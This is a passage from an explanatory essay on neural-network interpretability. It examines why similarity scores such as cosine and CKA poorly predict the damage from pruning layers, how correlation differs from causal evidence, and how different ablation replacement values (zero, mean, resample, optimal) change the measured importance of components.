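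The later layer turns (100, 1) into (100, 1000), which gives it a score of 0.89. Someone who pruned by similarity would therefore keep the layer that amplifies the signal and delete the one that supplies it. If the first number is N instead of 100, the supplying layer's score is about 1/(2N²), so increasing N can make the score as low as we like without changing the model's answer.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove a general version. For any set of distinct labeled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and has one layer with a cosine score of exactly ε, while all its other layers score higher. Deleting that layer makes the transformer label every input incorrectly.

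For the essential layer to have the lowest score, the other layers must make large changes, but these can be to numbers that don't affect the answer. The simplest version of the proof uses a stream of three numbers that starts at (0, 1, 0). The model is right if the first number ends up larger than the second, and the third doesn't affect the answer. With 100 as the large number, the three layers work as follows.

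| Layer | What it does | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | adds 100 times the first number to itself and takes 100 off the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Removing layer 2 leaves the stream at (0, 1, 0) and makes the answer wrong. The answer is still right when layer 1 is removed, although the stream ends at (101, 1, −100). The ranking is therefore wrong at both ends, because layer 2 is essential despite having the lowest score, and layer 1 is dispensable despite scoring 0.99.

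The theorem proves that such transformers exist, but not that training produces them. Hinostroza and colleagues set the weights by hand, and a trained model might rarely rely on one tiny change in this way. Still, the theorem rules out any guarantee based on the cosine score alone. Experiments are needed to measure how often the score is misleading in practice.

### Scores and measured losses in trained models

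Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from three language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers of each model, which are obviously important and behave as outliers. This left 28 layers per model and 840 combinations of layer and dataset in total.

The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after removing it was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A useful score should give a negative correlation, and removing layers with higher scores did tend to reduce accuracy more. But the relationship is weak. A straight-line prediction from the score would account for about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo (the squared correlations). Including the outer layers might have raised these figures, but those layers are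 already known to matter without a score.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by score and by measured loss. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong about 96.4% of the time, and pruning a model doesn't require exact ranks. If many layers can each be removed with almost no increase in loss, their order also matters little. It is more informative that 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong, although this depends on the study's cutoff between small and substantial errors.

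Layer 16 of OLMo has a low cosine score, which wrongly suggests that removing it would do little harm. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the model did no better than guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues interpret this as a snowball effect in a trained model, where later layers amplify what layer 16 adds. The low score and large loss fit that explanation, but the researchers did not trace the amplification.

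The effect of removing a layer also varied widely between tasks, and the cosine scores barely reflected these differences. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics exercises, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. For these two datasets, accuracy means predicting the last token of each example, which is much narrower than solving the exercise. The scores can miss such differences because they don't take the right answer into account. A layer can move the stream equally far on two kinds of text even if only one of the tasks depends on that movement.

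Whether a layer's importance depends on the task matters for interpretability as well as pruning. He et al. (2024) concluded that it depends little on the task, because their maps of cosine similarity scores looked alike across datasets. The accuracy measurements in Hinostroza et al. suggest that it does depend on the task.

Hinostroza and colleagues also revisited a result from Gromov and colleagues, who found that Llama 2-70B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. Gromov and colleagues took this as evidence that reasoning needs the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by repeatedly removing the layer whose deletion reduced accuracy the least. The model still scored above 75% on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, whereas pruning it by similarity caused an earlier drop. At least some of the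 early loss therefore came from the choice of layers.

### CKA in Pythia and Amber

A score can also work well in one family of models and fail in another. Kim and Lim tested CKA on five sizes of Pythia, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B by removing runs of two, three or four consecutive layers. In each case they chose the run with the highest CKA, which should be the safest to remove, and the run with the lowest, which should be the riskiest. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and calculated the rank correlation between a run's CKA and the perplexity after removing it, which should be negative if CKA is a good guide.

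In Pythia, representation similarity (CKA) predicted the damage from removing layers fairly well, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.81. The two removals from Pythia-6.9B described in the first section came from this test. Removing the run of three layers with the highest CKA did little damage, while removing the run with the lowest CKA severely damaged the model. In OLMo-1B, the correlations were about −0.7.

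In Amber-7B, the correlations between representation similarity and the damage from removing layers were close to zero. At every run length, removing the run of layers predicted to be safest did more damage than removing the one predicted to be riskiest. The intact model's perplexity was 11.0.

| Length of run | Highest-CKA layers | Perplexity without them | Lowest-CKA layers | Perplexity without them | Rank correlation |
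|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27–28 | 55.7 | 1–2 | 26.9 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 27–29 | 32.1 | 8–10 | 25.7 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 26–29 | 49.9 | 7–10 | 34.8 | −0.07 |

Removing layers 27 to 29 also did less damage than removing only layers 27 and 28, so layer 29 apparently hurt performance once the two layers before it were removed.

Depth may explain the difference between the families. The lowest-CKA runs in Pythia were in the early layers in 13 of 15 cases, and removing Pythia's early layers is very damaging. In Amber, the lowest-CKA runs were also in the first third of the model, but removing them did much less damage. CKA may have predicted damage well in Pythia partly because it distinguished early layers from late ones. Kim and Lim did not test this, but comparing only layers at similar depths could test it.

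They also ranked runs of layers by how much the layers compute jointly. For two layers, the measure is the length of δ divided by the length of everything the later layer adds. As in the first section, δ is the part of the later layer's contribution that exists only because the earlier layer ran. In all seven models, pairs of layers with a higher CKA tended to have less joint computation (rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66). This may partly explain why similarity often predicts the damage from removing a layer, since removal does less damage if later layers depend on that layer less.

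A good guide should give positive correlations. In Amber, joint computation gave 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32, ranking the runs better than CKA did. For two-layer runs in Pythia-6.9B, its correlation was only 0.11, though CKA's was −0.70. Joint computation was not consistently better, however. In Pythia-1B, removing the two-layer run with the least joint computation (layers 1 and 2) raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the run with the highest CKA raised it only to 76.3. Kim and Lim note that removing a layer can do a lot of damage even if it interacts little with the others, because its own contribution is large.

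### Changes of equal size

Kim and Lim also ran an experiment to separate the size of a change in the stream from its effect. For sets of two to six neighboring layers, they used an extension of δ to calculate the part of the last layer's contribution that requires every layer in the set. They subtracted this part from the stream just after the set's last layer and let the rest of the model run as usual. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

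Subtracting the joint computation raised perplexity more than subtracting the random direction in all 35 combinations of model and set size. For sets of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint computation multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random direction multiplied it by 2.0. The gap was often much smaller. In Amber-7B, the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05, and for sets of five layers in Pythia-410M they were 6.4 and 5.9.

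Both deletions move the stream by the same distance, so a score based on distance alone would be the same for both. The experiment shows directly that the size of a change doesn't determine how much it harms performance. It gives weaker evidence that joint computation is special, because the stream has at least a thousand dimensions and a random direction probably overlaps little with the directions that later layers use. Subtracting some other part of the last layer's contribution, scaled to the same length, would have been a stricter comparison.

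### Newer models and better uses of similarity

Pruning by the cosine score is also less reliable on some newer language models. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the ShortGPT method to several of them. Llama 2-7B got worse gradually as it lost layers, but Llama 3.1-8B broke down suddenly. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 52.8% after it lost six layers, and to 36.8% after it lost eight. Mistral-7B also broke down after losing enough layers.

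Chen and colleagues suggest that direction alone gives too little information, so they combine the cosine score with the size of what each layer adds. Their method kept the average accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B at 49.0% with eight layers removed, but it was hardly better than the cosine score with four or six removed. Size was not reliable by itself either. When they gave one of their two size measures 90% of the weight, the pruned model's accuracy collapsed.

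In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used cosine similarity, but they compared every layer with every other layer, not just its neighbor. They sorted the layers into groups with similar inputs and spread the removals across the groups. They removed seven layers from each of two models and averaged perplexity over three collections of text.

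| Model | Intact | Lowest cosine scores removed | Removals spread across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.5 | 67.2 | 42.0 |

Similarity evidently contains useful information that a layer-by-layer score leaves out. But the better method still raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B to about five times its original value. Yun and colleagues also chose the number of groups partly from pruning tests on the models they evaluated, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other models. They warn that high similarity does not necessarily mean that two layers do the same thing.

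Researchers have found that Qwen models have similar representations across much of their depth, while in Llama, OLMo and Mistral the similarity is more concentrated among nearby layers. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), earlier studies found that similarity patterns in image models depend on architecture, training method and size. If a similarity cutoff for removing layers worked for one model, it may therefore be wrong for another.

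### Similarity as a shortlist

Engineers use similarity only to shortlist layers for removal and then test the pruned model, so they can reasonably argue that the score doesn't need to be right about every layer. A layer like OLMo's layer 16 might get onto the shortlist, but the test would reveal the mistake.

The main advantage of using similarity to shortlist layers is speed. Scoring every layer by similarity takes one pass of the test inputs through the model, while measuring losses directly takes a separate pass for each deleted layer. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama 3 8B with each method. Using similarity took about 9 minutes on average, and measuring accuracy took 4.6 hours. They estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model by measured accuracy would take between one and nine days on two high-end GPUs.

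Viespoli and Nanni built a procedure of this kind for image models. It uses similarity to choose the order in which to remove parts, and tests to choose how many to remove. For each new dataset, the procedure removes parts in steps of at least four, trains a new classifier, and checks accuracy on held-out images. It stops when accuracy falls by more than a set tolerance, then selects the pruned version with the highest accuracy. This reduced computation by 13–27% on average, depending on the model, and changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.0 points. Chen and colleagues also used tests to set the balance between direction and size in their SimDiff score. They pruned the model with different settings and measured perplexity on 100 text samples.

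The reply successfully defends the procedure, but accepting it means no longer inferring from similarity that a layer is dispensable, because the test is what justifies removing the layer. He et al. drew their conclusion about tasks without such a test.

The ablation test also has to use suitable data. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by accuracy on a mixture of eight benchmarks, the pruned Llama 3 8B averaged 65.0% on those benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for the intact model and 60.1% for a version pruned by similarity. When they instead chose layers by how well the model predicted ordinary web text, the average fell to 50.2%, below the roughly 60% that pruning by similarity gave whatever data they used.

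Testing shortlisted layers one at a time isn't enough either. Hinostroza and colleagues identified the eight layers of Mistral whose individual removal hurt accuracy on MathInstruct the least. Removing all eight together left accuracy at 0.22. When they instead removed one layer at a time and retested all the remaining layers after each removal, accuracy was 0.44 after eight removals.

Finally, testing only the shortlisted layers can reveal an essential layer with a low score, but not a dispensable layer with a high one, such as layer 1 in the three-layer example. In Amber-7B, an engineer who tested only the runs with the highest CKA would have missed runs at the other end of the ranking whose removal did less damage. Engineers can guard against this by also testing a few layers with high scores, or a few chosen at random. If removing some of these does less damage than removing the shortlisted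 layers, the score is a poor guide for that model.

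## Why can a correlation not settle what a component does?

Cosine scores and CKA predicted damage well in some models and badly in others. Replacing them with another score computed only from recorded activations would not settle what a component does, because models that depend on different components can produce identical recordings.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B. The input x is +1 or −1, and each component writes a copy of x into its own slot of the residual stream. The last step computes an answer from the two slots, and the correct answer is x. Here are three versions of that last step.

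| The answer is the sign of | Recorded values of A, B and the answer | After deleting A | After deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's slot | x, x, x | no answer | correct |
| B's slot | x, x, x | correct | no answer |
| the sum of both slots | x, x, x | correct | correct |

In all three versions, A and B correlate perfectly with each other and with the answer. The recordings can't show which slot the model uses, because the two slots always match on natural inputs. Deleting A puts the model in the state (0, x), which no input produces, and the versions behave differently only after this change. Ablation is informative because it creates such states, but this also makes it hard to do well, since later layers may respond to the unusual state as well as to the missing information.

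The three versions have different weights in their last step, so a score that uses both the weights and the activations can in principle distinguish them.

### The causal ladder

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

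| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
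| Counterfactual | The model complied with this prompt. Would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

If h stands for the activations and y for the behavior, the first rung concerns p(y | h), the probability of the behavior among runs in which h took a given value. The second concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of the behavior when an experimenter sets h to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run. The two can differ whenever something earlier in the model affects both h and y, as x does in the toy model, so evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next.

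Calling a component dispensable is a second-rung (interventional) claim because it is about the effect of ablating that component. A cosine score or a probe provides only first-rung (correlational) evidence, however strong the correlation.

The third rung is more contentious. Joshi and colleagues place necessity there and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Yet Mueller, one of Joshi's coauthors, points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, since researchers can set any activation. I think the two positions mostly concern different questions. If a network is deterministic, an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without a head and learn what the model would have done without it. It is much harder to learn what the model would have done if it hadn't recognized the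 request as harmful, because the experimenter must know which activations carry that recognition and what to hold fixed.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They assigned claims to rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely by convention, so the figure measures ambiguous language more than false findings.

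### Selective neurons

Image classifiers provided an early test of whether a component that clearly encodes something is also important. Some neurons respond strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, and weakly to the rest. Researchers call this class selectivity, and a highly selective neuron seems necessary for recognizing its class.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in several image networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) summarizes the result by saying that units critical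 to the network were just as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) later confirmed this result for single units, but found some benefit from selectivity when many units were ablated cumulatively. Single-unit ablations may have missed this benefit because of redundancy between units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. Ablating a finished network can't reveal this, because it only tests whether the network still needs its selective units, not whether it needed them to learn.

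In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) studied groups of units in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). The units that linear probes picked out overlapped only weakly with the units whose ablation damaged performance. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense, because a unit can distinguish classes perfectly while contributing very little to the next layer.

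Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

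When Tiwari and colleagues ablated latents that ranked highly in both rankings, 13–27% of the model's answers flipped, depending on how many latents they ablated. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random latents flipped about 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half the statements and ablated them on the other half: shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%. Probe-only latents therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe predicted its size poorly. Ablating 16 latents chosen by both alignment and activation strength flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned latents. As with the image classifiers, knowing how active a component was, as well as what it encoded, helped predict the effect of removing it.

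### Attention heads that match known biology

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether heads that recover real biological relationships matter more than other heads. The main model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. It reads each cell as a list of genes, so its attention heads link genes to each other. Biologists have used those links to guess which genes regulate which.

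Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs from the TRRUST database. Each head's score was its AUROC, the probability that a known pair scores higher than one not in the database, where 0.5 is chance. The five best heads scored 0.70 to 0.75, and the average was 0.58.

The ablation test used a different task. In each of 280 experiments on K562 cells, a human leukemia line, biologists had turned down one gene and recorded which other genes changed. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 untreated cells through Geneformer and used the attention between the turned-down gene and every other gene to predict those changes. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704. The table gives the drop in AUROC after zeroing heads, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the ablation had no effect.

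| Heads zeroed | Drop for the heads that best match known regulation | Drop for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0002 (0.24) | not in this series |
| 10 | 0.0000 (0.94) | 0.0029 (0.009) |
| 20 | 0.0003 (0.60) | 0.0071 (below 10⁻⁸) |
| 50 | 0.0021 (0.10) | 0.0002 (0.35) |

Zeroing 20 random heads caused a significant drop in performance, while zeroing the 20 heads with the best biological match did not. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones. But the drop was small, about 3% of the model's advantage over chance, and zeroing 50 random heads caused no significant drop. The contrast therefore depends on which random heads the experiment drew.

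An ablation might also have no effect because it barely changed the model. Kendiukhov checked this for six related interventions, which either replaced selected heads' attention with uniform weights or zeroed whole MLPs. All six changed the model's internal states, with maximum cosine distances between 0.023 and 0.190. Making attention uniform in the ten best-matching heads hardly changed the AUROC, but it changed the model's final outputs 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads. So the best-matching heads do affect what Geneformer computes.

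There may be a simpler reason for that. Zeroing every head in layer 14 did not change the AUROC at all, and neither did zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Zeroing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. We would expect this if the predictions came from the attention in layer 13, the study's main layer, which has the same AUROC of 0.704 in the intact model. In that case, nothing that runs after that attention could change the result. Known regulation shows up most strongly in late layers, so many of the best-matching heads may come too late to affect the measurement, while most random heads come early enough. If so, the test is weak evidence that the best-matching heads are dispensable. A fair comparison would need random heads from the same layers.

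The study's other main result is independent of the ablations. Three simple statistics about each gene, such as its average activity, predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.895. Adding the attention scores did not improve the prediction, so attention can match known biology without adding predictive information beyond these statistics.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but cleaner comparison between two heads in the same layer. TabPFN-2.5 predicts a missing value in a table from other rows, and each of its 18 layers has three heads that compare the table's columns. On a task where the right answer was a × b + c, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer had equally focused attention, both with a normalized entropy of 0.22 (0 means that all the attention goes to one place, and 1 means that it is spread evenly).

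Ablating head 2 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating head 0 had almost no effect. The two heads also had similar entropy on a second task, with 50 columns, and again only head 2 had a large effect in that layer (0.066). A rule that kept or removed heads based on their entropy would have treated these two alike. The study used one model and two synthetic datasets, so it doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

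### Errors in both directions

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a language model had chosen the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer could still recover the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A probe can also succeed at too many layers to show which one matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, although interventions identified layer 5 as the causal hub.

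In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied small transformers that predict closing brackets in strings such as ([{}]). To choose the right bracket, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. They could decode each position's nesting depth with probes, but ablating the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random attention link.

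Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the vectors from which the attention layer computes its weights, and found that the depth and distance directions help to direct attention. The model apparently uses this information there, even though it did not need it where they had ablated it.

Removing a direction may not remove the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that after one ablation at layer 24 of a language model, probes could still read the supposedly removed information with 91–100% accuracy. If behavior doesn't change after an ablation like that, the result doesn't show whether the model needs the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends checking for this by training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result.

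It is the opposite mistake to dismiss a component because it has no readable role. Suppose a component adds 5 to a slot on every input, the input adds 0 or 1, and a later unit fires if the total is above 5.5. The component's output never varies, so it correlates with nothing, and no probe can read anything from it. Setting the output to zero still breaks the model, because the unit then never fires. Replacing it with its average of 5 changes nothing, so the result of the ablation depends on the replacement value.

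Trained models can contain components somewhat like this. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced how much each component of GPT-2 small contributed to a prediction. Components in the first layer contributed heavily whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, and the researchers compare them to a bias term, a constant that a network adds to every input. A search for components that respond to the task would miss them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a large contribution doesn't prove these components are necessary. Still, their lack of a task-specific role doesn't justify deleting them.

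### When a proxy is good enough

Correlational work can still be useful for understanding causes. Mueller argues that researchers who look for the algorithm behind a behavior are in effect looking for a causal mechanism, even when they use correlational methods, though Mueller expects these methods to be less faithful on average.

A more practical defense is that a method only needs to work. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed. I find this reply convincing for claims about mechanisms, but its standard is too strict for someone who only wants a list of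 components to test.

For that purpose, some scores are very good. Chen and colleagues built one from a model's weights and the activations of a normal run. It measures how strongly a component's output affects what later components read. For a later MLP, the score is

‖cW‖,

where c is the component's output and W is the matrix through which the MLP reads the residual stream. For a later attention head, the score is how much c's contribution to the head's attention scores varies between tokens. Only the variation counts, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. They then summed the scores over all later heads, or over all later MLPs.

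To test the scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input to later attention layers or later MLPs and measured the rise in perplexity on new text. In 156 such tests on Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the scores and the rise in perplexity within a layer averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across five sizes of Pythia, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Because the comparisons were within layers, the scores can't have succeeded merely by distinguishing early layers from late ones, as CKA may have done.

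The score does better than we would expect from a correlation alone because it includes part of the model's causal structure. ‖cW‖ measures how much of a component's output a later MLP picks up, which a cosine score does not. In the toy model at the start of this section, such a score would distinguish the first two versions.

The test was narrower than removing a component, though, because each ablation cut one kind of connection and left the others in place, including the component's direct route to the output. The researchers also tested models from only one family and chose about five components per layer, spread across the range of scores. That spread makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among components with similar scores.

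A proxy score is enough when someone has checked it against ablations on the same model, with the same kind of component and similar text, and when a mistake about any one component does little harm. An engineer with 100,000 neurons to consider can reasonably use such a score to decide which thousand to ablate first. The score isn't enough to show that a particular head is dispensable, because even a perfect rank correlation gives only the order of the losses, and the smallest loss might still exceed the acceptable margin. Checking components one at a time also doesn't validate the score for removing them together, since scores from an intact model can miss backup components.

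The engineer can estimate the proxy's error rate by ablating a random sample of the neurons it ranked as unimportant. If the sample has 200 neurons and removing each one does no harm, then the share of all neurons ranked as unimportant whose removal would do harm is probably below about 1.5%, which may be acceptable for a shortlist. That estimate applies only to neurons removed one at a time from that model, so a new model needs a new sample.

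## What should replace a component's output when it is ablated?

An experimenter who ablates a component has to choose a value to replace its output, because later layers will still read the residual stream. Leaving the component out is the same as adding zero to the stream, and later layers may treat that zero as meaningful. The choice of value can greatly affect the result. For example, the component in the last section added 5 on every input, so replacing its output with the average changed nothing, while replacing it with zero broke the model.

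### Five ways to ablate

The common methods differ only in the value that replaces the component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on input x into μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which removes both μ and δ(x). For mean ablation, the experimenter runs the model on the reference set and averages the component's output at each token position. Replacing the output with that average removes δ(x) but keeps μ. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged over 20,000 prompts of different lengths but pooled the later positions, because only the longest prompt has a token at the last position. Without pooling, the average there would be that prompt's own value and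 would reveal which prompt it was.

Resample ablation takes the component's output on a second, randomly chosen input and pastes it into the first run. The component does produce such values, but they carry information about the wrong input. In counterfactual ablation, the second input closely matches the first. For example, in one much-studied task, GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The experimenter changes the names and keeps the rest of the sentence, so the pasted value fits its surroundings. But the experimenter has to design such pairs for every task, and the pasted value still carries information about the words the two prompts share.

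Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. They find this constant by starting from the mean output and adjusting it by gradient descent.

The best constant replacement for a component's output can be far from the output's mean. Suppose a component writes +3 or −3 with equal probability, and a later unit squares that value. The unit computes 9 either way. Replacing the component's output with its mean, 0, changes the result to 0, while replacing it with a constant 3 or −3 leaves the result at 9.

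| Method | Replacement | What the later unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 or −3 | 9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0, the average of +3 and −3 | 0 |
| Resample | +3 or −3, from another input | 9 |
| Optimal | 3 (or −3) | 9 |

Zero and mean ablation can both give a component a value that it never takes in normal use. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared distance, but most of the later computations in a transformer are nonlinear.

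### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson measure the damage with the ablation loss gap,

Δ = E[ℒ(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A set to a, and ℒ is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions are identical. The gap compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the right answers. A component whose removal makes the model more accurate therefore still has a positive gap, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that a component is indispensable for the task.

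An ablation can raise the gap through deletion or spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information about the input that the component supplied. In spoofing, the replacement gives later layers misleading information. It may make them treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and create a combination that did not occur in training.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed and the model adjusted sensibly, it would assign each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead pastes in the component's value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. In both cases the component provides no information about the true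 input, so the extra loss comes entirely from spoofing.

The argument for using the constant that minimizes loss is that no replacement chosen without looking at the input can give a lower expected loss. If the replacement is drawn at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses that each possible replacement would give if it were used every time, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so they can't beat the best constant either. All of these methods remove everything the component supplied about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal gap to spoofing.

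They compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
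| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. The last column measures agreement with counterfactual ablation, which has its own faults, so a high value there doesn't show that optimal ablation ranks components correctly.

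Optimal ablation has weaknesses too. If every value that a component can take gives later layers specific information, no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constant may also bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. For example, on a task where the answer is nearly always "yes", the best constant might push the model towards "yes", and a component that normally worked out the answer would look unimportant. Testing the constant on inputs with a different mix of answers would expose this.

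The method also requires a lot of compute. The best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated, so each new combination needs its own search. Simpler methods remain in use. *Thinking Sparks!* zeroed heads because the mean replacements it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It describes the result as a test of sensitivity to head removal, not as the one correct measure of a head's effect.

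In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed a constant that takes less compute to find, a neuron's most common value. They ablated random sets of attention neurons in four models. When intact, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of its attention neurons ablated, it was correct 51.3% of the time using the most common value, 49.7% using the mean and 48.0% using zero. Resampling gave 18–27%, but they resampled from random characters, random tokens and generated text, which is harsher than using other prompts from the same task. In an image model, the three constants did about equally well. Most of the attention neurons have values centered near zero, so the constants are usually close together.

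### How strong is each ablation?

Different replacements also push a component by different amounts, and sometimes in different directions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a single scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For a component whose output is a single number, the strength of an ablation is

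dose = 2(m − v) / D,

where m is the midpoint of the component's values on the two prompts, D is the partner's value minus the current prompt's value, and v is the replacement. A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was. A dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite class, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between, where it favors neither class.

Suppose the component's value is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The midpoint is 2. On the first prompt D is 1 − 3 = −2, so mean ablation (v = 2) gives a dose of 0, and zero ablation gives

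2(2 − 0) / (−2) = −2.

Zero ablation therefore pushes the component past the opposite class. On the second prompt, D is +2, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2 and strengthens the original signal instead of removing it.

| Replacement | Dose on the first prompt (value 3) | Dose on the second prompt (value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own value | +1 | +1 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
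| Resampled value of 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled value of 1 | −1 | +1 |

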